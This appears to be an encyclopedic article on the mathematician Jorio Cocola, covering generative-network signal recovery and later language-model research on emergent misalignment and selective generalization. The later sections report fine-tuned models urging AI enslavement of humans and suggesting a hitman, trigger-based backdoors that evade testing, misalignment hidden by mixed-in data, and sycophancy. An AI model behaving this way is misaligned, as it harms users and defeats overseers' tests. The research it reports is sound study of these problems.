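# Jorio Cocola: from the mathematics of generative networks to how language models generalize

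## Career and publications

Jorio Cocola is a mathematician and machine learning researcher. Cocola's papers from 2019 to 2023 concern optimization and the theory of neural networks, and most were written at Northeastern University in Boston, often with the mathematician Paul Hand. They mainly concern inverse problems, in which an unknown signal must be recovered from indirect, incomplete or noisy measurements. The main tool they use is the generative network, a neural network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into a signal such as an image. Since 2025 Cocola has published on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on how a small amount of extra training changes their behaviour in situations very different from the training examples.

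The author page *Jorio Cocola* in a bibliographic database lists nine entries for the first period, beginning with a 2019 article in the *SIAM Journal on Optimization*. (One paper, on Sobolev training, appears twice, as a preprint and in conference proceedings.) By 2020 Cocola was in Northeastern's Department of Mathematics. Work from there includes *Nonasymptotic Guarantees for Spiked Matrix Recovery with Generative Priors* (Cocola, Hand and Voroninski, 2020), on recovering a signal hidden in a noisy matrix, and *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cocola and Hand, 2020), on a method of training neural networks. Vladislav Voroninski worked at the company Helm.ai. ML Anthology's page *Cocola, Jorio* adds *Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* (2022), written with Hand and Sean Gunn, which reached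 a journal in 2023. The sole-authored *Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors* (Cocola, 2022) still gave the Northeastern address in May of that year. *Hyper-Reduced Autoencoders for Efficient and Accurate Nonlinear Model Reductions* (Cocola, Tencer and colleagues, March 2023) placed Cocola at Harvard University, with no department or post. Cocola's co-authors on that paper worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research laboratory, and at the company NexGen Analytics.

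Cocola's next dated work, *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025), is in a different field. It compares seven ways to stop a language model from picking up unwanted behaviour while it learns something new. Cocola was one of four authors who contributed equally. They did the work in the spring 2025 cohort of SPAR, a research programme in which newcomers to AI safety carry out projects with mentors.

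MATS, a separate programme, pairs emerging researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security for twelve weeks in Berkeley, California, and some stay on for six to twelve months in London. Some mentors come from Truthful AI, a Berkeley research non-profit directed by Owain Evans. According to MATS's *Truthful AI*, this stream covers dangerous capabilities and deception in language models, and its mentors are Evans and Jan Betley, a former software developer who moved into AI safety in 2023. Evans's home page, *Owain Evans*, lists "Jorio Coccola", a misspelling, among the people mentored in 2025, with the current role "MATS scholar". The page's list of recent papers is dated September 2025.

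Evans and Betley also co-wrote Cocola's next paper, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025), which reported that narrow and individually harmless training examples can broadly change a model's behaviour. Their forum post, *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, credits Betley, Cocola and Dylan Feng with equal contributions. MATS lists the paper, dated December 10, 2025, under the heading "MATS Alumnus" and the names of Cocola and Feng.

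The selective generalization project came from SPAR, although Alex Cloud, one of its co-authors, is also among Evans's listed mentees at MATS. Of the two 2025 projects, only the December paper is connected to MATS. A later copy of the MATS entry for Betley, Cocola and colleagues, from July 2026 or after, lists the same two names under the heading "MATS Fellow", which links both people to the programme but doesn't give their current employers.

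| Date | Work | Co-authors | Journal, conference or programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Second-order conditions for optimization in infinite dimensions | not given in the bibliography | *SIAM Journal on Optimization* |
| 2020 | Cocola and Hand on Sobolev training | Paul Hand | Machine Learning, Optimization, and Data Science |
| 2020 | Cocola and colleagues on spiked matrix recovery | Paul Hand, Vladislav Voroninski | NeurIPS |
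| 2021 | Further work on spiked matrix models | not given in the bibliography | *Entropy* |
| 2022 | Cocola on non-expansive generative networks | none | NeurIPS |
| 2023 | *Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* | Sean Gunn, Paul Hand | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* |
| March 2023 | Cocola and colleagues on hyper-reduced autoencoders | John Tencer, Francesco Rizzi, Eric Parish, Patrick Blonigan | preprint |
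| July 2025 | Azarbal and colleagues on selective generalization | Ariana Azarbal, Matthew Clarke, Cailley Factor, Alex Cloud | SPAR |
| December 2025 | Betley, Cocola and colleagues on weird generalization | Jan Betley, Dylan Feng, James Chua, Andy Arditi, Anna Sztyber-Betley, Owain Evans | MATS |

### Papers outside signal recovery

Cocola's 2019 article *Extending the Pennisi-McCormick Second-Order Sufficiency Theory for Nonlinear Programming to Infinite Dimensions* concerns constrained optimization, which means making a quantity as small as possible while respecting limits on the variables. Slopes alone identify candidates for a minimum, some of them false, so mathematicians also examine curvature. In *Second Order Conditions for Constrained Minima*, McCormick gave two sets of curvature conditions, one that every local minimum must meet and one that guarantees a local minimum. The 2019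 article, as its title indicates, extends the guarantee to problems with infinitely many variables, such as those where the unknown is a whole curve.

That step takes work because the guarantee depends on the curvature having a smallest positive value. Curvature that is positive in every direction always has one when there are finitely many variables, but with infinitely many it can approach zero along a sequence of directions. An example is f(x) = Σ (xₙ²/n − xₙ⁴), where x is a sequence of numbers with a finite sum of squares. At x = 0 the function curves upwards in every direction, but its value is −12/n² at the point whose only nonzero entry is 2/√n, in place n. These points get arbitrarily close to zero as n grows, so zero is not a minimum. A valid theorem therefore has to assume more than positive curvature.

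The 2020 paper with Hand studies Sobolev training. Ordinary training adjusts a network until its outputs match a target function's values at a set of inputs. Sobolev training also fits the function's derivatives at those inputs. One use is distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. Earlier experiments had found that the method improves accuracy on new data, especially when examples are few, but nobody had established when gradient-based training would reduce the combined error in values and derivatives.

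Cocola and Hand did so for a simple network with one hidden layer of m units. Each unit passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, an operation known as ReLU. For n inputs xᵢ, with target values yᵢ and target slopes hᵢ along k chosen directions Vᵢ, the training loss is

L(W) = ½ Σᵢ (f(W, xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ½ Σᵢ ‖Vᵢᵀ∇ₓf(W, xᵢ) − hᵢ‖².

They proved that if the layer is wide enough, then with high probability over the random starting weights, this loss falls to zero exponentially fast under gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The result assumes that the inputs have unit length, that no two are identical or opposite, and that the chosen directions are nearly perpendicular to the input. If the network has bias terms, which are adjustable constants inside each unit, the unit-length inputs need only be distinct.

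The proof tracks the network's errors rather than its weights. A matrix H, made up of inner products of the network's gradients, determines how fast the errors shrink. In a wide random network, all of H's eigenvalues start out positive, so every combination of errors shrinks. The network has so many units that each has to change only a little to fit the data. H therefore stays close to its starting value, and the errors keep shrinking.

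The theorem requires the width m to grow like n⁶k⁴/λ⁴ (leaving out the size of the targets and the allowed chance of failure), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of H at random weights. Cocola and Hand could guarantee only that λ exceeds a multiple of 1/n², so the required width can therefore grow as the fourteenth power of the number of data points, far beyond practical networks. They expected sharper techniques to lower this dependence. The theorem also covers only the training data. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) cites it for convergence to a global minimum and studies the error on new inputs, which it leaves open.

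The 2023 preprint on hyper-reduced autoencoders is about engineering simulation. A fluid simulation divides space into cells and tracks a very large set of numbers through time. A reduced-order model tracks only a handful. A decoder network expands a short latent code into a full state, and at every time step a solver searches for the code whose expanded state comes closest to satisfying the physical equations. (The signal recovery papers analyse a similar search, with measurements in place of equations.) Training the decoder on full simulation states takes a lot of computation, which Cocola and colleagues set out to reduce. Their method uses a matrix factorization to select a small sample of cells, then adds the neighbouring cells needed to evaluate the equations. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore data, is trained on the values in those cells alone. Finally, a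 fast linear formula fills in the rest of the grid.

They tested the method on the two-dimensional Burgers equation, a standard simplified model of fluid flow, using a grid of 60 by 60 cells. The latent code reduced each full state from 7,200 numbers to five. With the more accurate of two time-stepping schemes, errors stayed below 1% for all test cases within the training data's range of starting conditions, even with as few as 50 sampled cells plus their neighbours. Cutting the number of training simulations from ten to four made little difference. Errors grew outside that range of starting conditions. Adding random noise to the latent code during training produced more consistent networks. In a comparison of 14 networks trained with noise and 14 without, those trained with noise clustered at low error. However, the test problem was small, and when the preprint appeared, the method had yet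 to achieve its purpose of making training practical for large simulations.

### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

The 2025 work starts from fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A developer supplies example requests with the desired answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until such answers become likely. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can lead to broad harmful behaviour, called emergent misalignment, even though one would expect the model to learn only the task in the examples.

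A team that included Betley and Evans, but not Cocola, first reported the effect in 2025 and extended the work in *Nature* in January 2026. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with a program, and the answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman as an option to a user who was tired of their husband.

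The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selected set of such questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. GPT-4.1, the newest model tested, did so about 50% of the time, which is the source of the often repeated figure of "as many as 50% of cases". Weaker models hardly showed the effect, and the rate stayed under 10% on the main questions for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model from Alibaba. The questions were chosen to bring out the behaviour, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

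Three comparisons narrowed down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned in this way. Neither did models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, although they obeyed such requests and the insecure-code models typically refused them. The most telling comparison kept the insecure code and changed only the request, so that the user explicitly asked for flawed code, for example for teaching, and the broad misalignment did not appear. Betley and colleagues hypothesized that the misalignment depends on the intent the answers seem to reveal, not on the code alone.

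The effect does not require code either. In another experiment, the training data were number sequences generated by a model instructed to be "evil and misaligned". The researchers removed the instructions before fine-tuning GPT-4o on the numbers, many of which had bad associations, such as 666. GPT-4o became misaligned, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Fine-tuning could also produce a model that misbehaved only when the request contained a trigger, such as a particular word, so a test without the trigger would miss the problem.

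The team also tested whether a developer could avoid the problem by stopping training after a model had learned the coding task but before it became misaligned. They compared checkpoints, taken every ten steps, of Qwen models trained on secure and insecure code. The models began to differ in the code they wrote before step 40, and in their alignment only after it. But skill at the task and misalignment both kept increasing past that point, so stopping early would have sacrificed some of the skill. The effect also does not depend on the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the base version of the same Qwen model, which had not had that training, often gave misaligned answers, and did so more often than the assistant version under the same test.

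## Recovering signals with generative networks

In most of the inverse problems that Cocola studied, there are fewer measurements than unknowns. The unknown signal y is a list of n numbers, such as the pixels of an image. A measuring device returns m numbers, each a weighted sum of the entries of y plus some error:

b = Ay + η

The matrix A holds the weights, which are known, and η is the noise. When m is smaller than n, infinitely many signals fit the same measurements, even without noise. With 1,000 unknowns and 100 measurements, the candidates fill a space of at least 900 dimensions. Choosing among them requires a prior, an assumption about what kind of signal y is.

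The older assumption is sparsity, which means that in a suitable basis only s of the signal's n entries differ from zero. Efficient algorithms can recover such a signal from about s log n random measurements. A generative prior instead assumes that y = G(x), where G is a trained generative network and x is a latent code of k numbers, with k much smaller than n. One then looks for the code whose output best fits the measurements, by minimizing

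f(x) = ½‖b − AG(x)‖²

In tests on images, methods using generative adversarial networks (GANs) needed five to ten times fewer measurements than methods based on sparsity, according to Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2020) in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*. A GAN learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

### Searching for the latent code

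The usual way to minimize f is gradient descent, which changes x in small steps, each in the direction that lowers f fastest. This would lead to the best code from any starting point if f were bowl-shaped. But G is not linear, because its ReLU units switch on and off as x changes. As a result, f is made up of many curved pieces and may have dips or flat places far from the true code, where the search would stop. In practice gradient descent usually worked anyway, and mathematicians wanted to know why.

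They studied a simplified network with d layers,

G(x) = ReLU(W_d ⋯ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x))),

whose weights are independent random draws from a Gaussian distribution. Hand and Voroninski had shown that if every layer is sufficiently wider than the one before, f has only one misleading place away from zero. It lies near −ρx*, where x* is the true code and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the depth.

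The false solution exists because random ReLU layers pull directions together. Two opposite codes are 180 degrees apart, but their outputs are about 90 degrees apart after one layer and about 71 degrees apart after two. So in a two-layer network, a code pointing opposite the true one still produces a signal that partly resembles the right one. Suppose that the true code x* has length 1, that the layers preserve length on average, and that the measurements preserve distances. The loss is then 0.5 at x = 0 and falls to about 0.45 at −0.32x*, where its slope is zero, while the loss at x* is zero.

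*A Provably Convergent Scheme for Compressive Sensing under Random Generative Priors* (Huang, Hand and colleagues, 2021) gave an algorithm that avoids this trap. Before each step, the algorithm compares f(x) with f(−x) and flips the sign of x if that lowers the loss. In the two-layer example, the flip moves the search from −0.32x* to 0.32x*, where the loss is only about 0.23, and gradient descent can continue from there to the true code. Cocola used the same algorithm in the papers that followed.

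### A signal hidden in a noisy matrix

The 2020 paper with Hand and Voroninski concerns a different kind of measurement. Each of N samples is a random multiple of one hidden signal y*, plus noise. Stacked as rows, the samples form the matrix

Y = uy*ᵀ + σZ,

where u holds the random multiples, Z the noise and σ its strength. This is the spiked Wishart model. Its signal part has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same vector. (The paper also covers the spiked Wigner model, in which noise obscures the symmetric matrix y*y*ᵀ.) Principal component analysis, the classical method, estimates y* as the direction in which the samples vary most. It needs at least on the order of n samples. With fewer samples and strong noise, its answer can be almost perpendicular to the truth.

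Sparsity reduces the number of samples needed to estimate y*. If y* has s nonzero entries, about s log n samples contain enough information. However, the known methods that work with so few samples require an impractical amount of computation, and the known efficient algorithms need about s² samples. For s = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means 10,000 samples instead of 100. Researchers call this a statistical-computational gap. There is strong evidence, though no unconditional proof, that no efficient algorithm can close it. Part of that evidence is a link to the planted clique problem, which involves finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network and which computer scientists conjecture is hard.

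Cocola and colleagues replaced sparsity with a generative prior and minimized

f(x) = ¼‖G(x)G(x)ᵀ − M‖²,

where M is the samples' covariance matrix after subtracting the part expected from noise, and the norm adds up the squares of all entries. They proved that, for a random network with expansive layers, every nonzero point has a downhill direction unless it is close to the true code or to a negative multiple of it. The loss is higher near the negative multiple than near the true code. Close to the true code, the error in the signal is at most on the order of √(k log n / N), if one leaves out factors that depend on depth. The number of samples therefore has to grow in proportion to k, not k². Apart from the logarithm, no method could do better even if y* were known to lie in a particular flat k-dimensional space.

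This result only suggested that the gap was absent. Knowing that the landscape has no other traps does not establish how many steps the search takes, or whether it stays near the true code after arriving there. Cocola, Hand and Voroninski (2021) proved the gap's absence in *No Statistical-Computational Gap in Spiked Matrix Models with Generative Network Priors*. They showed that, with the sign check, the descent method reaches the optimal error rate in a number of steps that grows polynomially.

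None of this makes the sparse problem easier. A sparse signal's s nonzero positions can be chosen from n in an enormous number of ways. A generative network describes its signals by a code that can vary smoothly, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow. The method also requires all the network's weights. Cocola and colleagues compared this to giving a sparsity-based method the basis in which the signal is sparse.

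They checked the prediction on simulated two-layer networks with a hidden layer of 500 units, an output of 1,500 and latent codes of 40, 60 or 100 numbers. The errors grew in proportion to the predicted rate, and the curves for the three code sizes overlapped. But the theorem is far from covering networks like these, because it requires each layer to be wider than the last by a factor that grows at least as fast as d¹⁹², where d is the number of layers. The three mathematicians said the dependence on depth was probably very conservative, since they had concentrated on getting the dependence on the code size k right.

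### Networks with contractive layers

The requirement that layers expand was a problem even without such large constants, because real image generators often have contractive layers. In StyleGAN, a well-known generator of faces, layers near the end have more outputs than the finished image has pixel values. The original theory required each width nᵢ to exceed nᵢ₋₁ log nᵢ₋₁ times a factor that depends on depth. Daskalakis, Rohatgi and Zampetakis removed the logarithm in 2020, but their layers still had to expand. A survey that year listed contractive layers as an open problem, and Cocola solved it for random networks in the single-author 2022 paper.

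The obstacle was a property called the Weight Distribution Condition (WDC), which limits how far a layer can distort the angles between its inputs. For an input r, let Wᵢ(r) be the weight matrix of layer i with zeros in the rows of all units that r leaves switched off. The WDC requires

‖Wᵢ(r)ᵀWᵢ(s) − Q(r,s)‖ ≤ ε

for every pair of vectors r and s with nᵢ₋₁ entries. Here Q(r,s) is the average of the product Wᵢ(r)ᵀWᵢ(s) over random Gaussian weights, and ε is a small tolerance. If θ is the angle between r and s, then

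Q(r,s) = ((π − θ)/2π) I + (sin θ/2π) M,

where I is the identity matrix and M swaps the directions of r and s and sends everything perpendicular to both to zero.

The case r = s shows why this rules out contractive layers. Q is then half the identity matrix, so the units that r activates must together preserve all nᵢ₋₁ dimensions of the input, which takes at least nᵢ₋₁ units. The input −r activates a separate set of units, which must do the same. A layer that satisfies the WDC with a small tolerance is therefore at least twice as wide as the layer before it, whatever its weights are.

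Cocola's observation was that the recovery proof never needs so much. A layer inside a network does not receive every possible vector, only those that the earlier layers can produce from a latent code. The Range Restricted Weight Distribution Condition (R2WDC) requires

|⟨(Wᵢ(r)ᵀWᵢ(s) − Q(r,s))u, v⟩| ≤ ε‖u‖‖v‖

only when r and s are outputs of the earlier layers, and u and v are differences between such outputs. For the first layer, which can receive any code, the two conditions are the same.

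In the first of the proof's two parts, Cocola showed that the weaker condition is enough for the algorithm. The gradient of f contains products of the form Wᵢ(r)ᵀWᵢ(s), which act only on vectors that the R2WDC covers. Starting from the last layer and working back, one can replace each product with its average and keep the error small. This gives the same simple formula for the gradient as the WDC, so the convergence proof of Huang and colleagues still applies.

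The second part shows that random networks can satisfy the R2WDC without expanding. A ReLU network is linear on each of a finite number of regions, so its outputs lie on a finite collection of flat pieces, each with at most k dimensions. A random layer treats one such piece correctly, with high probability, if its width is a sufficiently large multiple of k. To cover all the pieces at once, the width has to grow only with the logarithm of their number. The resulting requirement is n₁ ≥ Ck for the first layer and

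nᵢ ≥ C k log ∏ⱼ₌₁ⁱ⁻¹ (e nⱼ/k)

for the later ones, where C grows polynomially with 1/ε. Each width now has to be large compared with the latent code, but not compared with the previous layer. In an appendix, Cocola constructed a network that meets this condition and becomes narrower at every layer after the first. With ten layers, its widths fall in the proportions 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 10.

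The main theorem assumes random Gaussian measurements whose number m also grows in proportion to k, apart from logarithms and factors depending on depth. With high probability, the algorithm approaches the true code from any nonzero starting point. After a number of steps on the order of 1/ε, the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor at each step until only the effect of the noise is left. That effect is at most on the order of √(k/m)‖η‖, up to logarithms, whereas the earlier analysis guaranteed only ‖η‖. With 100 times as many measurements as latent numbers, the new bound is about ten times smaller. The same change of condition extends earlier guarantees for denoising, spiked matrices and phase retrieval, in which the measurements lose their signs.

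A network with a latent code of 20 numbers and layers of 500, 300 and 784 units breaks the old rule at the step from 500 to 300. The new theorem does not rule out that step, because 300 is still 15 times the size of the code, but it covers a network with these widths only if C is at most about 3.6. The theorem also requires ε to be below a constant divided by d⁹⁰, which is about 9 × 10⁴² for d = 3, so C is very likely far larger than 3.6.

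The same power of d affects how Cocola's result compares with an earlier one. In 2021, Babhru Joshi and colleagues allowed some contractive layers, using an algorithm that does not follow the gradient. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they needed layer i to have 5ⁱ times as many units as the latent code has numbers, and the number of measurements to be 2ᵈ times the size of the code. In a ten-layer network, the last layer must therefore be about 5¹⁰, or 9.8 million, times the size of the code. Cocola replaced these exponentials with polynomials, which are smaller for sufficiently deep networks. At ten layers, however, d⁹⁰ is 10⁹⁰. Even if C grew only in direct proportion to 1/ε, and ignoring the other constants, the polynomial would be smaller than 5ᵈ only beyond about 320 layers.

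So the theorem shows that, in principle, gradient descent can work with contractive layers without exponential requirements, but it gives no usable widths for a real network. Cocola's experiments suggest a milder dependence on depth than the theorem's. A practical variant of the algorithm recovered signals from random networks with non-expansive layers, using fewer noisy measurements than unknowns.

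A more basic limitation is that the theorem assumes independent Gaussian weights, which trained networks don't have. It also leaves out the bias terms that real networks normally include. In 2020 Cocola and colleagues defended the Gaussian model by citing evidence that trained weights share some properties with Gaussian matrices, and by noting that research on random measurements had led to practical advances in sparse recovery. Those are reasons to study the model, but they don't show that its guarantees hold for a trained generator. The theorem also assumes that the network can produce the true signal exactly, which it rarely can for a real photograph.

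### Training the intermediate layers

The paper with Gunn and Hand addresses that last problem in practice. A signal's representation error is its distance from the closest output the network can produce, so searching over latent codes cannot remove it. Other researchers had reduced this error by also searching over values inside the network. Intermediate Layer Optimization (ILO) first finds the best latent code and then adjusts the values at a later layer to improve the fit. The Multi-Code GAN Prior (mGANprior) combines the intermediate values produced by several codes, using adjustable weights.

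Both methods used networks trained in the ordinary way, so the search could move to intermediate values that training had never covered. *Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* proposes including such values in training. The method splits the network into a first part g₀ and a second part g₁. Ordinary training uses outputs g₁(g₀(z₀)) from random codes z₀. Gunn, Cocola and Hand trained networks for ILO on these outputs and also on g₁(g₀(z₀) + z₁), where z₁ is random noise added at the intermediate layer. The same weights produce both kinds of output, and the second network of the GAN scores both. This takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

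A small linear model illustrates the benefit. Suppose that real signals have the form W₁(W₀z₀ + z₁), where W₀ is known and W₁ has to be learned. If training leaves out z₁, it determines W₁ only in the directions that W₀ can produce, so a later search in other directions relies on undetermined weights and some error remains on average. If training includes z₁, it recovers W₁ completely, and the error is zero when there are at least as many random measurements as intermediate values. The argument assumes unlimited training data and known inputs for each training signal, so it explains the idea but does not predict the results for a GAN.

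For those, the three researchers trained generators on one collection of face photographs and tested them on another, at 256 by 256 pixels. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which a gain of 1.6 decibels means about 31% less squared error. For ILO, they averaged over 100 photographs. When there were 15% as many random measurements as unknowns, the new training gained 1.59 decibels. In filling in missing pixels, it gained 1.88 decibels with half the pixels visible, but only 0.29 with 5% visible.

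The gains for mGANprior were mostly larger. The 2022 preprint averaged them over five sets of 12 photographs, and they reached 2.5 decibels with half the pixels visible. With 1% visible, neither method clearly benefited, and ILO did slightly worse, though within the margin of error. When the task was to enlarge small images, the new training improved mGANprior's results by 2.25 decibels if the height and width had been halved, but not if they had been reduced to a sixteenth. Overall, the new training helps when there is a moderate amount of data and does little when there is almost none.

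Researchers were still studying learned priors in 2026, with a wider range of models. In *Error Analysis of Bayesian Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, Hosseini and Huang (2026) discuss GANs alongside newer models that gradually transform noise into data, and consider the theory of inverse problems with such priors still limited. Cocola's theorems do not cover diffusion models, which generate a signal by removing noise in many steps. These models can in principle produce any signal, so they avoid the strict limit of a short latent code.

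## Selective generalization: learning a skill without the side effects

Cocola's first published work on language models concerns selective generalization, Azarbal and colleagues' term for training that spreads a new capability broadly without spreading unwanted behaviour. They posted their results on the AI Alignment Forum on July 16, 2025.

The problem goes beyond plainly bad data such as insecure code. Nobody can reliably predict how a model will generalize, and a useful dataset may have flaws that its makers missed. Some behaviour is also acceptable in one role but dangerous outside it. The post gives the example of a model that manages workers, which might benefit from modest power-seeking only in that job.

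The post gives an example from Cocola's earlier work, in which a model fine-tuned on apparently benign "risky" economic decisions came to prefer alternative media that promote conspiracy theories. One reader thought this description too strong. The reader said that the training file also contained general risk-taking scenarios, and that its answers went against the conventional advice to take a guaranteed payoff. In the reader's view, training had made the model contrarian, so it picked the contrarian media. The discussion contains no reply. The objection makes the result less surprising, but a developer who wanted only a bolder investment adviser would still have got an unwanted change. The finding is weak evidence either way, because the post doesn't name the model or say how often it showed this preference.

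### The objective and its restriction

Azarbal and colleagues stated the goal formally. Let T be the task to learn, such as a type of mathematics problem, and G a range of situations outside it. Three scoring functions rate a model's answers, and training should make all three scores high:

- task performance, on new examples from T
- capability generalization, on related skills in G that the training data did not teach directly
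- aligned generalization, on behaviour in G

The problem would be easy if a developer could add examples of good behaviour for every situation in G. The four lead authors and Cloud therefore limited themselves to proxy alignment data, a small set of good examples that covers only some of the situations that matter and must be less than a quarter of the size of the training data. Real developers face a similar limit, since no dataset covers everything users might ask.

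### Seven methods

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the cross-entropy loss, L_CE, which is low when the model gives high probability to the answers in the training data. The simplest method adds the proxy data to the task data and trains on the mixture. A weighted version multiplies the loss on the proxy data by a factor λ, so that a small set counts for more. (The post's appendix has eight entries because it lists these two versions separately.)

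Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. It raises the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's above what it was in the original model.

Two methods keep the model close to its original state on the proxy data. The KL penalty discourages changes in its output probabilities, and the representation constraint penalizes the average squared change in its internal activations, layer by layer.

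Gradient projection alters the training step itself. If g_T is the gradient of the loss on the task data and g_A the gradient on the proxy data, the method replaces g_T with

g_T − (g_T · g_A / ‖g_A‖²) g_A,

which is perpendicular to g_A. For g_T = (3, 4) and g_A = (0, 2), the result is (3, 0). A small step along this direction lowers the task loss and leaves the proxy loss almost unchanged.

The remaining two methods use LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices to add to them. O-LoRA trains one set of matrices on the proxy data and another on the task, with a penalty for overlap between them. After training, Safe LoRA subtracts the weights of a raw language model from those of its safety-trained version, treats the difference as the direction of alignment, and projects the changes from fine-tuning onto it.

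### How the KL penalty works

With the KL penalty, the training loss becomes

L = L_CE(T_train) + β · E[D_KL(p_tuned(y|x) ‖ p_original(y|x))],

where the average E runs over requests x in the proxy data, y is the model's output, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)).

It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose that a user states something false and the model can either agree or disagree. If the original model agrees 10% of the time and the tuned one 90%, the divergence is

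0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A rise from 10% to only 20% costs 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.04 nats, a fortieth as much. The penalty therefore allows small drifts and strongly resists reversals.

The method compares the trained model with the original model rather than with the answers in the dataset. This makes it less sensitive to poor answers, but it also preserves any faults the original model had. The penalty applies directly only to requests in the proxy data, so its effect on other requests depends on how the model generalizes from those.

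### Bad medical advice

The first experiment used Qwen3-8B and a dataset of harmful medical advice that causes emergent misalignment. Azarbal and colleagues wanted a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved well on every other subject. The bad advice stood in for any behaviour a developer might want in only one setting. Their proxy data was about 300 helpful, harmless and honest answers, although the appendix gives the number as 221.

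Another language model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored the answers from 0 to 100. The original Qwen3-8B's answers never scored below 80, so the team counted any answer below 80 as misaligned. They measured task performance as the share of misaligned answers to eight medical questions, and general alignment as the share of aligned answers to the broad questions from the original emergent misalignment study.

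Simply mixing in the proxy data failed and slightly lowered general alignment. Giving that data more weight raised alignment, but the model learned less of the medical task. The same trade-off appeared across the methods, and the KL penalty and DPO best combined alignment with learning the task. Longer training with the KL penalty improved its results further. Safe LoRA did worse than the others, and O-LoRA did so poorly that the team left it out of the plots. Results varied little from run to run.

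A commenter was surprised that the KL penalty did so much better than mixing. If the original model had written the good answers, the two methods would be close relatives. The average loss on text drawn from the original model is

E[−ln p_tuned(y)] = H(p_original) + D_KL(p_original ‖ p_tuned),

where H, the entropy of the original model's output, does not change during training. Training on such text therefore also minimizes a divergence from the original model, with the two models in the opposite order. In the example above, the costs come to about 1.76 and 0.04 nats in either order. The commenter also asked how good examples could possibly make a model less aligned.

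One of the authors replied that the answers had not come from the original model, so mixing taught Qwen3-8B the particular patterns of that dataset, whereas the KL penalty kept it close to its own earlier behaviour. The author also conceded that some of the preferred answers in the data, which came from a collection of paired answers, were better than their alternatives but not good. The author agreed that repeating the experiment with answers from the original model would be valuable.

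This concession narrows the finding about mixing, since these particular examples may have caused the failure. In the post's appendix, the team reports that mixing in a more diverse set of safety examples worked better. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) also had more success in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and added 5% ordinary instruction data, or about 270 examples. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 19.75% to 4.42%, but about 52% of answers to medical questions were misaligned with or without the extra data.

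Kaczér and colleagues' best method selected added examples by how much more probable their answers were under an aligned model than under several deliberately misaligned ones, and it left out refusals. With the same amount of added data, general misalignment fell to 1.48%, and the model still learned the medical task. They counted only scores below 30 as misaligned, so these rates aren't directly comparable with results based on a threshold of 80. But the results show that mixing in a few hundred well-chosen examples can achieve much of what the 2025 post found mixing could not.

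Such low rates may still overstate how well the method works. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing in good data can hide broad misalignment, which then reappears when a request resembles the bad training examples.

Later work also supports the idea that good examples can do harm. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), models learned behaviour that was right in the training context and carried it into another context where it was wrong. Checking each training example on its own would not have revealed the problem. Depending on the model, misalignment rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on questions of gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy.

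Medical advice may also be an unusually hard test. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), stopping training early prevented emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, but in models trained on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared early, as they learned the task. The proposed explanation is that medical advice is closer in meaning than code to the questions used to test alignment.

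### Agreement with false claims

For the second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues made a dataset in which every answer was correct. They used greatest common divisor problems to fine-tune a small version of Google's openly available Gemma model, with about two billion weights. In some examples the user asked for the answer. In others the user proposed an answer and asked the assistant to confirm it. The proposed answer was always right, so the assistant always agreed. Nothing in the data indicated whether it should agree because the answer was right or because the user had proposed it.

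Training improved the model's mathematics, including its skill with remainders, which were not mentioned in the dataset. This improvement is capability generalization as the formal objective defines it. The usual way of finding a greatest common divisor depends on remainders. Dividing 48 by 36 leaves a remainder of 12, and dividing 36 by 12 leaves no remainder, so the greatest common divisor of 48 and 36 is 12.

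But the model also became more sycophantic, meaning it agreed more often with users' false claims. To separate sycophancy from ignorance, the team considered only questions the model answered correctly when asked directly. Sycophancy increased on questions about greatest common divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medical advice. The increase was larger for other mathematics than for capital cities or medical advice.

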